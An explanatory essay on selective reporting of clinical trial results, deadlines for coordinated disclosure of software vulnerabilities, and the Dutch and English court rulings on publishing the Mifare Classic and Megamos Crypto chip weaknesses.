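Both the VIGOR paper and the 2001 paper on Study 329 had passed peer review. Referees normally read the manuscript, not the records behind it, so they could not notice heart attacks that the authors had left out or a teenager whose suicidality the company had recorded under a milder heading. Anyone could read the published papers, but they contained only what the sponsors had chosen to submit. Correcting the Vioxx paper took an FDA review and a subpoena, and correcting the paroxetine paper took a state lawsuit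 and the original patient forms.

### Checking the journals against the regulator's files

Two scandals don't show how common this was. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and looked for the same trials in medical journals. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application, specify its methods in advance and hand over the raw data afterwards, so they can't quietly drop a disappointing trial or change what counts as success. For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues worked from paper copies that other researchers had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

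The study found strong publication bias, meaning that whether and how a result gets published depends on the result itself. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
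| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%).

Unpublished trials account for about half of that gap. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, readers would have seen 37 successes in 51, or 73%. The other half comes from 11 trials that failed by the FDA's standard but were published as successes. Each of their articles presented a favourable result as if it were the trial's main outcome. Nine omitted the real main outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

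The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the published articles exaggerated the benefit by about a third. A patient weighing this benefit against the side effects would have been using an inflated figure.

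The companies may not be to blame for all of this. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the missing trials were never submitted or whether journals had rejected them, and editors like positive results. Editors are harder to blame for the articles that omitted the main outcome, since the authors knew what it was and the editors may not have.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later extended the comparison to 105 trials, including the original 74. Of the 52 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 25 were published in journals. Ten of those were reported as positive, and another five had abstracts that made the result sound better than it was. A doctor reading only the abstracts could therefore have recognised 10 of the 52 trials as failures.

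### Compulsory registration and reporting

The remedy was to give the public something like the FDA's file. Researchers now have to enter many trials in a public registry at the start, along with the outcome they plan to measure. Outsiders can then notice if a trial goes unpublished or the paper reports a different outcome. Researchers also have to post the results in the registry afterwards, whether or not a journal publishes them.

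The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, made registration and reporting of results compulsory for certain trials. Researchers running these trials must now register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report results within 12 months of finishing data collection on the main outcome, although they can apply to delay reporting by up to two more years.

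Publishing a journal article does not satisfy the law. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that journals can take a long time to publish results, often let authors misreport their planned outcomes, and tend to give less complete safety data. The Bennett Institute, a research group at Oxford, monitors compliance because the registry doesn't publish a list of the trials the law covers. The law exempts early safety trials, behavioural treatments and surgical techniques, among other things, and doesn't cover most of the half a million studies in the registry.

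Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. But the sample is small (the 47% is 7 of 15 trials), and the comparison covers the drugs' efficacy, not their safety.

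In their list of 30 trials, all 22 with a registry number were published in some form, while six of the eight without one were never published. Registration may not be the only reason, since the unregistered trials could simply be older, and companies had become more careful in general after the lawsuits and bad publicity. Registration also didn't guarantee honest reporting. The maker of desvenlafaxine combined two failed registered trials into a single paper with a positive result.

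Many researchers have ignored the law. Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues at the Bennett Institute examined more than 4,200 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. They found that 41% had met the deadline and 36% had not reported at all, according to IFLScience. The FDA can fine a late sponsor more than $11,000 a day for each trial. It could have collected more than $4 billion by the end of that period, according to Medical Xpress (2020), but it had imposed no fines.

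It still hasn't. Since 2013 the FDA has sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices of noncompliance (McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*). On 30 March 2026 it sent a milder message to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. The FDA estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no results in the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* gives a figure of 21.5%, from a widely used independent tracker. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, blames the poor enforcement partly on the law, because officials have to study each trial's file to find out whether the law covers it.

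If we take the lower figure, the share of missing results has fallen considerably from the 36% that DeVito counted. Most of that improvement had happened by February 2024, when 22.6% were missing, according to figures that Worst Pills, Best Pills took from the Bennett Institute's tracker. These later counts also treat results that arrived years late the same as those that arrived on time, so they are a poor measure of punctuality.

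### Companies report more often than universities

DeVito's team found that hospitals, universities and other non-commercial sponsors were more likely than companies to break the reporting law. The worst offender was the US government itself. The FDA's 2026 figures don't separate companies from universities, but more limited studies point the same way:

- In the European Union's trial register, 68.1% of commercial trials and 11.0% of non-commercial ones had posted results by the end of 2016. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* found almost the same gap among trials authorised in Hungary.
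- In Saudi Arabia, companies had posted results for 119 of 247 completed trials (48%), and other sponsors for 26 of 686 (4%), as *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* reported in 2026. Most of these trials were probably under no legal duty to post results in the American registry that the study used.
- *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* looked at Swiss trials and counted journal articles as well as registry entries. In registries alone, results were available for 54% of company trials and about 3% of those run by academic investigators. Counting every source, it was 70% against 45%.

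The Swiss figures suggest that registry counts make universities look worse at reporting results than they are, because many academics publish an article but never fill in the registry form. Even so, more than half of the completed academic trials in that study had no results reported anywhere.

The usual explanation is neglect. Swiss investigators who had failed to register a trial said that they lacked time or money, didn't know about the requirement, or had an ethics committee that didn't enforce it. In a survey published in 2018, only 35% of American academic organisations had any policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities than in companies, but adds that writing up a treatment that didn't help does little for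 an academic's career. If so, academic neglect distorts the evidence in the same direction as commercial secrecy, because trials of treatments that didn't help are the most likely to go unreported.

Companies have staff to handle the paperwork, and they need a regulator's approval. The law probably helps too. Among trials of one class of diabetes drugs, sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 that the American law covered, but for only 177 of the other 687 (*Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*). *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* found that companies published more often and sooner than other sponsors, but it found no sign that the law had caused the difference.

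Companies now report trial results more often than universities do, at least in registries, even though they have a stronger motive to hide unfavourable ones. University scientists are free to publish a failed trial, but often nobody checks whether they do. Reporting more often doesn't make companies more candid. Merck gave the FDA the correct number of heart attacks while doctors were reading the wrong one, and a company can still post an unfavourable result in a registry and promote a more flattering paper. But outsiders are now more likely to catch this, because they can compare the paper with the registry entry.

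## Software flaws and the publication deadline

Merck could leave heart attacks out of a paper because it held the trial data. A software company has less control over bad news about its product, since anyone with a copy can look for flaws. In security research, a vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A vulnerability is both an adverse finding and a misuse-enabling one. Over about thirty years, much of the field has settled on coordinated disclosure with a publication deadline that holds even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw.

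### How the deadline arose

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw normally reported it privately, either to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) or to the CERT Coordination Center, a government-funded security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Many vendors ignored these reports or took months to act on them. A flaw that customers had never heard of did a vendor little harm, while fixing it took programmers away from features that customers would pay for. After the public mailing list Bugtraq opened in 1993, frustrated researchers used it to publish the full details of flaws and force vendors to act. This practice, known as full disclosure, sometimes included posting working exploit code before any patch existed. Critics objected that it left users defenceless until a patch was available.

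CERT/CC chose a compromise in October 2000, when it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish earlier or later in special cases, for example if attackers were already using the flaw. It would still not publish exploits, according to *Government Technology*. The 45-day rule remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

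The best-known deadline is now the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives vendors. Google set up the team in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its disclosure FAQ that Google's researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Vendors took more than six months to fix many of the flaws and never fixed some of them.

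The team has adjusted its rule several times. In 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix nearly ready, because one vendor's monthly patch release had been due two days after the deadline. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early. Since 2021, when a vendor meets the deadline, the team has published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details.

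In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial is aimed at what Willis, who introduced it, calls the "upstream patch gap". A phone contains software from dozens of suppliers, and when one of them finishes a fix, the phone's owner stays exposed until the phone maker builds it into an update. Project Zero normally won't share its reports with other affected companies, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and slow patches. The public notice at least lets a phone maker know that it should ask its supplier about a fix.

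Willis doesn't think the notices help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. The argument is convincing for a product as large as Windows, but less so for a small library that decodes one type of image, where an attacker who learns that a serious flaw exists has much less code to search.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Most Android phones include audio software called the Dolby Unified Decoder. Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio messages automatically, so the decoder may process a stranger's file before the owner touches the phone. In 2025 Google's Project Zero spent about three weeks preparing to examine the decoder, and one researcher then found a serious flaw in less than two days. An attacker could use it to run code on the phone. On Google's Pixel phones, the attacker could then use a second flaw, in a driver, to take control of the whole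 device. Google Project Zero (2026) later published the dates.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the decoder flaw to Dolby |
| 84 | 18 September | The first fix goes out, to Google's ChromeOS laptops |
| 90 | 24 September | The 90-day deadline passes |
| 104 | 8 October | Google's Pixel team receives a fix from Dolby |
| 111 | 15 October | Project Zero publishes the flaw |
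| 139 | 12 November | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to ship a fix |
| 193 | 5 January 2026 | Google ships a fix for Pixel phones |

This was a success under Project Zero's rules because a fix came on day 84. But Pixel owners then spent 82 days with a flaw that anyone could read about. SecurityWeek reported that Project Zero had also released code that made the decoder crash. A crash is far short of a takeover, and the team had needed about eight person-weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack.

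Project Zero attributes part of the delay to how companies rated the flaw. Dolby (2025) rated it "Medium" and suggested in its advisory that the flaw was dangerous in combination with other known Pixel flaws. Project Zero replied that an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, and that almost every modern attack on a phone needs a second flaw to get full control. Android rated it "Moderate", while Samsung rated it "Critical" and shipped its fix 54 days before Google did.

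Google was also responsible for the second flaw. Project Zero reported it on 20 June and published it 90 days later, while it was still unfixed. Google did not ship the fix until January. Android has since changed its ratings, so it would now rate a flaw like the one in the decoder as critical. In November 2025, Project Zero reported another Pixel driver flaw with the same impact as the earlier one, and Android rated it "High" and patched it in 71 days (Google Project Zero, 2026). Supporters of deadlines would hope to see a faster fix like this after such a public failure, though a single case doesn't prove much.

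### Do vendors patch faster under pressure?

The most direct evidence is from the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined CERT's records with those of SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors.

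These flaws were not made public or kept secret at random. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the researchers' data as a simple survival curve and found that it did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. This may be because finders are more likely to keep the worst flaws private and vendors fix those first anyway, which would make secrecy look effective in a raw comparison. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but only as well as the severity scores allow, so the 29 days are best treated as a rough estimate.

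Project Zero's own record is more recent and much larger, covering 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline by 29 July 2025, including some that vendors still had time to fix. Project Zero had published 95 of them without a patch. Of the 1,927 flaws since it introduced a 14-day grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. About one in eight of these fixes came in the two weeks after the deadline, which suggests that many vendors schedule their work around it.

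These figures have no control group. The old fixes that took over six months are a useful comparison, but the whole industry may have become faster since then. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of other people's because only its reports came with a deadline. Where this happened, part of the improvement came from delaying fixes for other flaws, which may have been more serious.

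The 2025 trial makes individual fix times visible. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public tracker listed 57 resolved reports from that year, with a median fix time of 42 days. Three had taken more than 90 days. Another six reports were past the deadline without a fix, five of them for flaws in Google's own Android or Pixel products. Two of the Pixel flaws were still unfixed 231 days after being reported. Google's security researchers evidently apply the deadline to Google's products, but they have had limited success in getting the company to meet it.

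Vendors are hard to rank because they count a flaw as fixed at different points. The developers of the Linux kernel, the open-source core of many operating systems, fixed five reported flaws in 7 to 31 days. Microsoft took 75 to 103 days to fix the twelve Windows flaws in the Google Project Zero tracker for 2025. But Microsoft's date is when users could install the update, while Linux fixes still had to pass through the companies that build products on Linux. The trial was supposed to show how long fixes take to reach users, but so far the tracker gives no date on which any user's device was first protected for 46 of the 57 reports resolved in 2026.

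### Do attackers use what researchers publish?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied what attackers do with published flaws in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to record attacks. They checked the traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws over nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and others had a patch.

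Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, so at least some attackers already knew about those flaws. Publishing a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks and then a gradual decline, while a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks. The researchers expected both effects, since a patch fixes the flaw but also reveals it to attackers. However, the study used honeypots, which can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and only 38 of the flaws were secret even at the start.

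*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws whose details the finder had released in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But the total volume of attacks did not change, according to a Temple University summary of the study. The attacks came earlier, and they also ended sooner, according to *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016). An organisation that patches within days might prefer this, while one that needs months would be worse off.

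A later industry study examined 473 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in 2019. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers had a 47-day head start on defenders, according to an SC Magazine article by the company behind the research. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing an exploit early did not make companies hurry to fix the problem, which counts against the original argument for full disclosure. But the sample includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show how often they ignore a published exploit.

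Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unfixed flaws neither helps nor hinders attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another way in. The argument seems sound for most of its reports, but it is weaker for the Pixel case, where both links in the chain were public and unfixed from mid-October to January.

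### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

If nobody else could find a flaw, a vendor could take as long as it liked to fix it. The case for a deadline therefore depends partly on counterfactual possession, which here means the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Project Zero says it can't know whether this happens with any particular flaw, but that it happens often enough to affect its policy.

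Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits whose owners had kept the underlying flaws secret from vendors. They estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris searched for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

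The studies' results may differ because they sampled different flaws. Attackers keep flaws that they expect to stay hidden, whereas many people hunt for bugs in popular browsers to earn rewards. Both studies mostly counted reported rediscoveries and didn't include attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet, so the true rates could be higher.

We can convert these annual rates to 90-day rates by assuming that the chance of rediscovery is constant through the year. If the annual rate is r, the chance within 90 days is 1 − (1 − r)^(90/365).

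- At 5.7% a year, the chance is about 1.4%.
- At 15% a year it is 3.9%, and at 20% it is 5.4%.

Over six months, the chance of somebody else finding the same flaw would be roughly 3 to 11%. That risk is small for a single flaw, but it adds up over many. If all 2,131 flaws on Project Zero's list had stayed secret for the full 90 days, we'd expect somebody else to have found about 30 of them at the lowest rate and 115 at the highest.

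The assumption of a constant rate may be badly wrong. In the Android data, Herr and colleagues found that 20% of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days and only slightly more within 120. Researchers often look for flaws in the same places at the same time, perhaps because a new tool or a recent paper drew their attention there. For flaws like these, a 90-day wait would be about four times as risky as calculated, and most of the risk would come early. The studies also predate AI systems that can find flaws in bulk, and these systems will probably make rediscovery more common.

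### After the patch

Even a vendor that meets every deadline can't protect users who don't install the update. Many of them have no choice. A phone update may have to wait for approval by the mobile network, and some manufacturers deliver updates late or never. Project Zero's 30 days help people who patch within a month. People with an abandoned phone get no benefit from the delay, and publication leaves them worse off. (Owners of hardware that nobody can patch are in the same position permanently.)

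Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, by comparing the program before and after the update to work out what was wrong. Project Zero says attackers do this quickly, even if the vendor and the finder keep the technical details to themselves. The honeypots recorded a spike in attacks after patches for secret flaws, which is consistent with this. Finding the flaw is even easier in open-source software, because anyone can read the changed lines as soon as a developer posts them, sometimes before users can install an update. Withholding the finder's report for another month mainly keeps it from attackers who can't or won't analyse the patch, and from defenders, who rarely have time to analyse every patch.

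Some vendors release a patch without saying that it fixes a security flaw, hoping not to draw attention to the flaw before users have updated. But a capable attacker may study the patch anyway, while a user who sees "minor improvements" has no reason to install it promptly. A phone maker that uses a supplier's code has no reason to hurry either. Silence works best, and is least necessary, when updates install automatically within hours, as they do in some web browsers. Project Zero publishes its findings after a fix, so vendors can't keep those flaws quiet for long, but Project Zero has no such control over flaws that vendors find themselves.

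### The vendors' case for more time

Vendors who want longer delays argue that publishing a flaw before a patch exists exposes users to attacks for no good reason, so the vendor should set the date. They can also point out that a vendor has to reproduce the flaw, look for others like it, and test the fix on every version that customers use. Rushing can lead to bad patches, and Project Zero has seen several first attempts that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Coordinating a fix across many companies takes longer, and fixing hardware takes longer still. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor chips, but it says Google has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

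When each flaw is considered on its own, the vendors often have the better argument for delay. Suppose a fix needs another 90 days. The risk that someone else finds the flaw in that time is perhaps 1 to 5%, while publishing now reveals it to everyone. Waiting looks safer unless attackers are already using the flaw or users can protect themselves without a patch.

The argument for the deadline depends on whether it makes vendors fix other flaws sooner. Google's earlier experience suggests that many vendors will ask for more time if a finder always agrees to wait. Project Zero therefore has to publish an unfixed flaw occasionally so that other vendors believe it will do the same to them. It has done this in about 3% of cases since 2015, which seems reasonable if the deadline has cut months off the time vendors took to fix many of the other 97%. The best evidence that it has is Google's experience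 before and after adopting the deadline, and nobody has tested how much a deadline of 60 or 120 days would change the results.

### Legal duties to report flaws

CERT and Project Zero set their own deadlines, and vendors have no legal duty to meet them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024 and applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. It does require them to have a policy on coordinated disclosure and to comply fully by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The duty to report flaws started earlier, in September 2026.

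That duty applies once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The duty doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has reported but nobody is known to have exploited, so the Act doesn't replace the 90-day deadline.

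While the Act was being drafted, many security specialists objected that governments would receive details of unpatched flaws. An intruder who broke into the reporting system could steal those details, and an intelligence agency might be tempted to use the flaws. China goes further and has, since 2021, required vendors to report flaws to the government within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. France protects researchers who report a flaw in good faith, but only if they report it exclusively to the national cybersecurity agency, so a researcher who also posts it on a public mailing list loses that protection.

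## Two court rulings on publishing flaws in chips

Google's Project Zero can give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw because most of them can write a patch and send it to users in that time. The chips in many travel cards and car keys can't be patched, so fixing a weak design means replacing the chip, sometimes in millions of objects. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands twice found weaknesses in such chips, and both times a company asked a court to stop them from publishing. A Dutch court refused in 2008, but the English High Court granted the request in 2013, and that paper came out two years late.

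### The travel card

The Mifare Classic is a contactless smart card whose chip exchanges encrypted messages with a reader. Passengers paid fares with it on London's transport network, and the new Dutch public transport card used the same chip. The Mifare Classic also opened doors in office buildings, including Dutch government ones. Its maker, NXP, said it had sold more than a billion of the chips, according to the Dutch factsheet *Kwetsbaarheden Mifare Classic chips in toegangspassen*. NXP relied partly on keeping the encryption method secret to protect the card.

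In March 2008 a group led by Bart Jacobs, a professor at Radboud, showed that the chip's protection was weak. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) explains that the group had worked out the chip's secret mechanisms itself. It did this by analysing the messages between chip and reader and building on other people's published research, according to SecureIDNews' *Dutch researchers publish Mifare hack* (2008). The legal news site Out-Law reported that someone who exploited the flaws could clone a card, travel free and add credit from a laptop.

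Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it immediately told NXP and the Dutch government about the results in confidence and withheld further details from the public. It sent NXP the finished paper in June and planned to publish in October, about seven months after first telling the company. Project Zero later allowed roughly the same time for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The university also offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, reported that NXP did not accept. In July NXP went to court, and the judge temporarily barred the researchers from discussing their findings.

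NXP argued that an attacker who knew only the encryption method would still need considerable expertise, but that ready-made software and equipment would make attacks easy. It wanted to prevent large-scale cloning of cards. Radboud replied that a ban would restrict academic freedom and that society could benefit from the research only if it became public.

On 18 July the court in Arnhem ruled for the university. It held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. The UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) quotes a report that the judge would allow limits on speech only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society". The court gave weight to scientific publication and to the public's interest in learning about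 a product's shortcomings so they could act on them. The university said the judge also found that the researchers had acted with due care.

According to Silicon Semiconductor, the court added that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article. This is a good answer to NXP's complaint about its own losses, but a weaker one for a transport operator or office building owner who had bought the card in good faith and would suffer the fraud or break-in.

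The researchers presented the paper in October, as planned. After the ruling, NXP said some customers would need years to change their systems. It promised to send customers information on detecting misuse, and said it already had techniques for spotting tampered cards. By 2010 it also sold a card that used AES, an encryption standard that outside experts had studied for years, but customers still had to pay to replace the cards already in use.

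### The car key

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right key is present. A chip in the key and a unit in the car prove their identities to each other by exchanging encrypted messages. Megamos Crypto was one of the most widely used immobiliser chips. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) lists many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models that had used it. Verdult and Garcia had also worked on the Mifare paper, and Garcia had since moved to the University of Birmingham.

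The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal* counted 26 affected manufacturers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *VW Hushed Up Auto Security Flaw for Two Years* reported more than 100 affected models. The chip's Swiss maker claimed to have sold over 100 million immobiliser chips, but this total included other types, so the number of vulnerable cars was lower. No reliable count is available, though the judge spoke of millions of Volkswagens.

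The researchers began the project after Dutch police told them that thieves were sometimes stealing cars in ways nobody could explain. The police suspected that the thieves were using devices sold for diagnosing faults in cars. The researchers found weaknesses in the way carmakers set up the chips, and a more basic one in the encryption. They warned the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at a conference in Washington.

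Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013. The researchers had warned the chip's maker but not Volkswagen, much as Project Zero later warned Dolby but not the phone makers. The chip maker had a generous nine months' notice, but Volkswagen had only three months, which was very little time for a company that might have to change its keys and its cars.

Volkswagen asked the researchers to leave the secret algorithm out of the paper, and they refused. It then argued in court that publication could help thieves, "especially a sophisticated criminal gang with the right tools", as quoted in Fudzilla's *Scientist banned from revealing security codes*. The researchers denied that the paper taught anyone to steal a car. They said they looked for flaws so that companies could fix them, and that a ban would deny car buyers crucial information about their vehicles.

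On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, meant to last until a full trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech, but said "there is another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". His order allowed the researchers to publish a redacted version, but they withdrew the paper instead. In August Verdult spoke at the conference but left out the paper's technical core. He and his colleagues published the paper's cryptographic hash to prove that it already existed, as Partnership on AI suggests for authors who delay publication.

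The dispute ended through negotiation rather than at the full trial. After more than a year of talks, Volkswagen agreed to publication once the authors removed one sentence, which described a component of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). The paper appeared in August 2015.

### Why the courts disagreed

Both judges considered the same article of the European Convention, and both thought academic freedom mattered. The Dutch court seems to have started from a strong presumption in favour of publishing. English law also required Birss to be "exceedingly slow" to restrain publication unless the claimant would probably win at trial, according to *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a summary on a motor-law blog. But he thought that either Volkswagen or Thales, which had devised the algorithm, probably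 would win.

The reason was how the researchers had obtained the algorithm. They had studied the chip's behaviour for the travel card, but for the car key they had extracted the algorithm from a €1,000 program made for people who repair immobilisers, which they bought from a Bulgarian company. An earlier English judgment had held that someone who buys a product may take it apart to learn its secrets, even encrypted ones, so the researchers might have had a good defence if the Bulgarian company had obtained the algorithm by examining the chip under a microscope. But Birss found the program's origins "murky" and thought the researchers should have realised this, so he concluded that publishing the algorithm would probably breach a confidence.

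This distinction makes sense in trade secret law, but it has little to do with danger to car owners. The court heard that the researchers could have paid a laboratory about €50,000 to extract the algorithm from the chip. The resulting paper would have been just as useful to a thief, but Volkswagen would have had a much weaker legal claim. A company could also win an injunction against a harmless paper if its author had used the wrong source.

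The Dutch court also praised the researchers' care, whereas Birss dismissed their talk of "responsible disclosure" as self-justification. Critics of his judgment replied that he had misunderstood the term, which security researchers take to include setting a publication date in advance. Birss treated the researchers' refusal to delay publication as irresponsible, but Project Zero's policy is to refuse most requests for delay.

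The cost of replacement probably made Volkswagen's case more sympathetic. A transport operator can issue new cards and look for suspicious transactions in the meantime, but a carmaker has to alter both the key and the equipment in the car. Some of NXP's customers also faced years of work, though, so the difference was one of degree. Both rulings were preliminary decisions by single judges in different legal systems, so they don't establish a general rule for hardware.

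A researcher therefore can't easily predict whether a court will allow a paper, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop publication. In an earlier American dispute, Princeton researchers withdrew an accepted paper after a threat under copyright law. According to the legal site Lawfare, anti-hacking laws in the United States and Britain add to the risk because they often don't distinguish criminals from honest researchers. Lawfare quotes a researcher who emailed people to warn them about a security incident and was then confronted by police with machine guns.

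Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas interviewed security researchers about legal risk for a study published in 2026. The advocacy group disclose.io, in *Above the Parapets*, calls it the first study of its kind, though Park and Thomas recommend disclose.io as part of the solution. Interviews like these are useful for learning how fear changes people's work, but they can't measure how many flaws went unreported as a result.

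### Did two years' delay protect car owners?

The best argument for the injunction is that it kept a clear, free explanation from people who could follow a paper but couldn't extract the algorithm themselves. It also gave the companies time to act. Caution before a full trial was understandable, because a court can lift an injunction later but can't undo publication.

The delay may not have helped much. The police already suspected that thieves had electronic tools, and anyone could buy the program from which the researchers had extracted the algorithm. The Cambridge security specialist Ross Anderson objected that the ban wouldn't stop criminals but would keep honest people from learning what was wrong. The motor-law blog answered that Volkswagen and Thales knew about the weakness and could fix it. This would be a strong reply if the companies could have fixed the cars already on the road.

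The industry could fix only part of the problem. By 2015 Verdult and colleagues understood that it had taken measures against the two attacks that exploited poor setup, and they believed some new models had changes. But fixing the weakness in the encryption required a complete redesign of the cipher. They thought it infeasible to stop that attack if someone had access to both the car and its key, as a parking attendant might. The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* concluded that the problem had gone unfixed, which seems right for most existing cars.

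Some owners could also have protected themselves. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) reports that knowledgeable users could make some of the repairs to the chip's settings. Few drivers own the equipment, but a garage or an enthusiasts' club might have offered the service. The injunction kept the instructions from these people as well for two years.

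The terms of the settlement also weaken Volkswagen's case. If removing one sentence was enough to hinder thieves, the paper could have appeared without it in 2013. If it wasn't, thieves received most of what the judge had wanted to keep from them in 2015, when most of the same cars were still in use because cars last much longer than two years. The delay protected owners only to the extent that companies used it to replace vulnerable parts, or that thieves would otherwise have exploited the paper during those two years.

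The reported theft figures don't show whether the injunction prevented any thefts or whether the paper caused any. The Independent reported that thieves took nearly 70,000 cars in Britain in 2014 and that four in ten car thefts in London involved electronic hacking. It didn't say how many of these cars had a Megamos chip or how the thieves defeated it. To measure the effect of publication, someone would have to compare thefts of affected models with thefts of similar cars before and after August 2015. From the technical evidence, I would guess that the injunction prevented few thefts, but the first-hand evidence is too thin to rule out a larger effect.

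### When the only fix is replacement

A deadline puts pressure on a software company because it can avoid embarrassment by finishing a patch, which costs almost nothing to copy to each user. In 2015 BMW issued a patch for a different security flaw in more than two million vehicles. Repairing a weak chip requires new parts for each car and someone to fit them. At $50 a car, for example, repairing a million cars would cost $50 million. A carmaker may prefer some bad publicity to that bill, especially since the owner or the insurer pays when a thief takes the car.

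Disclosure is more useful for cars that haven't been built yet. Verdult and colleagues estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more, which is trivial in a new car. Similarly, the Dutch were still introducing their transport card when the Radboud group tested it, so officials could take the flaws into account before committing further. If researchers kept a flaw secret until every vulnerable product had worn out, the company could go on selling the weak chip to customers who didn't know about the flaw.

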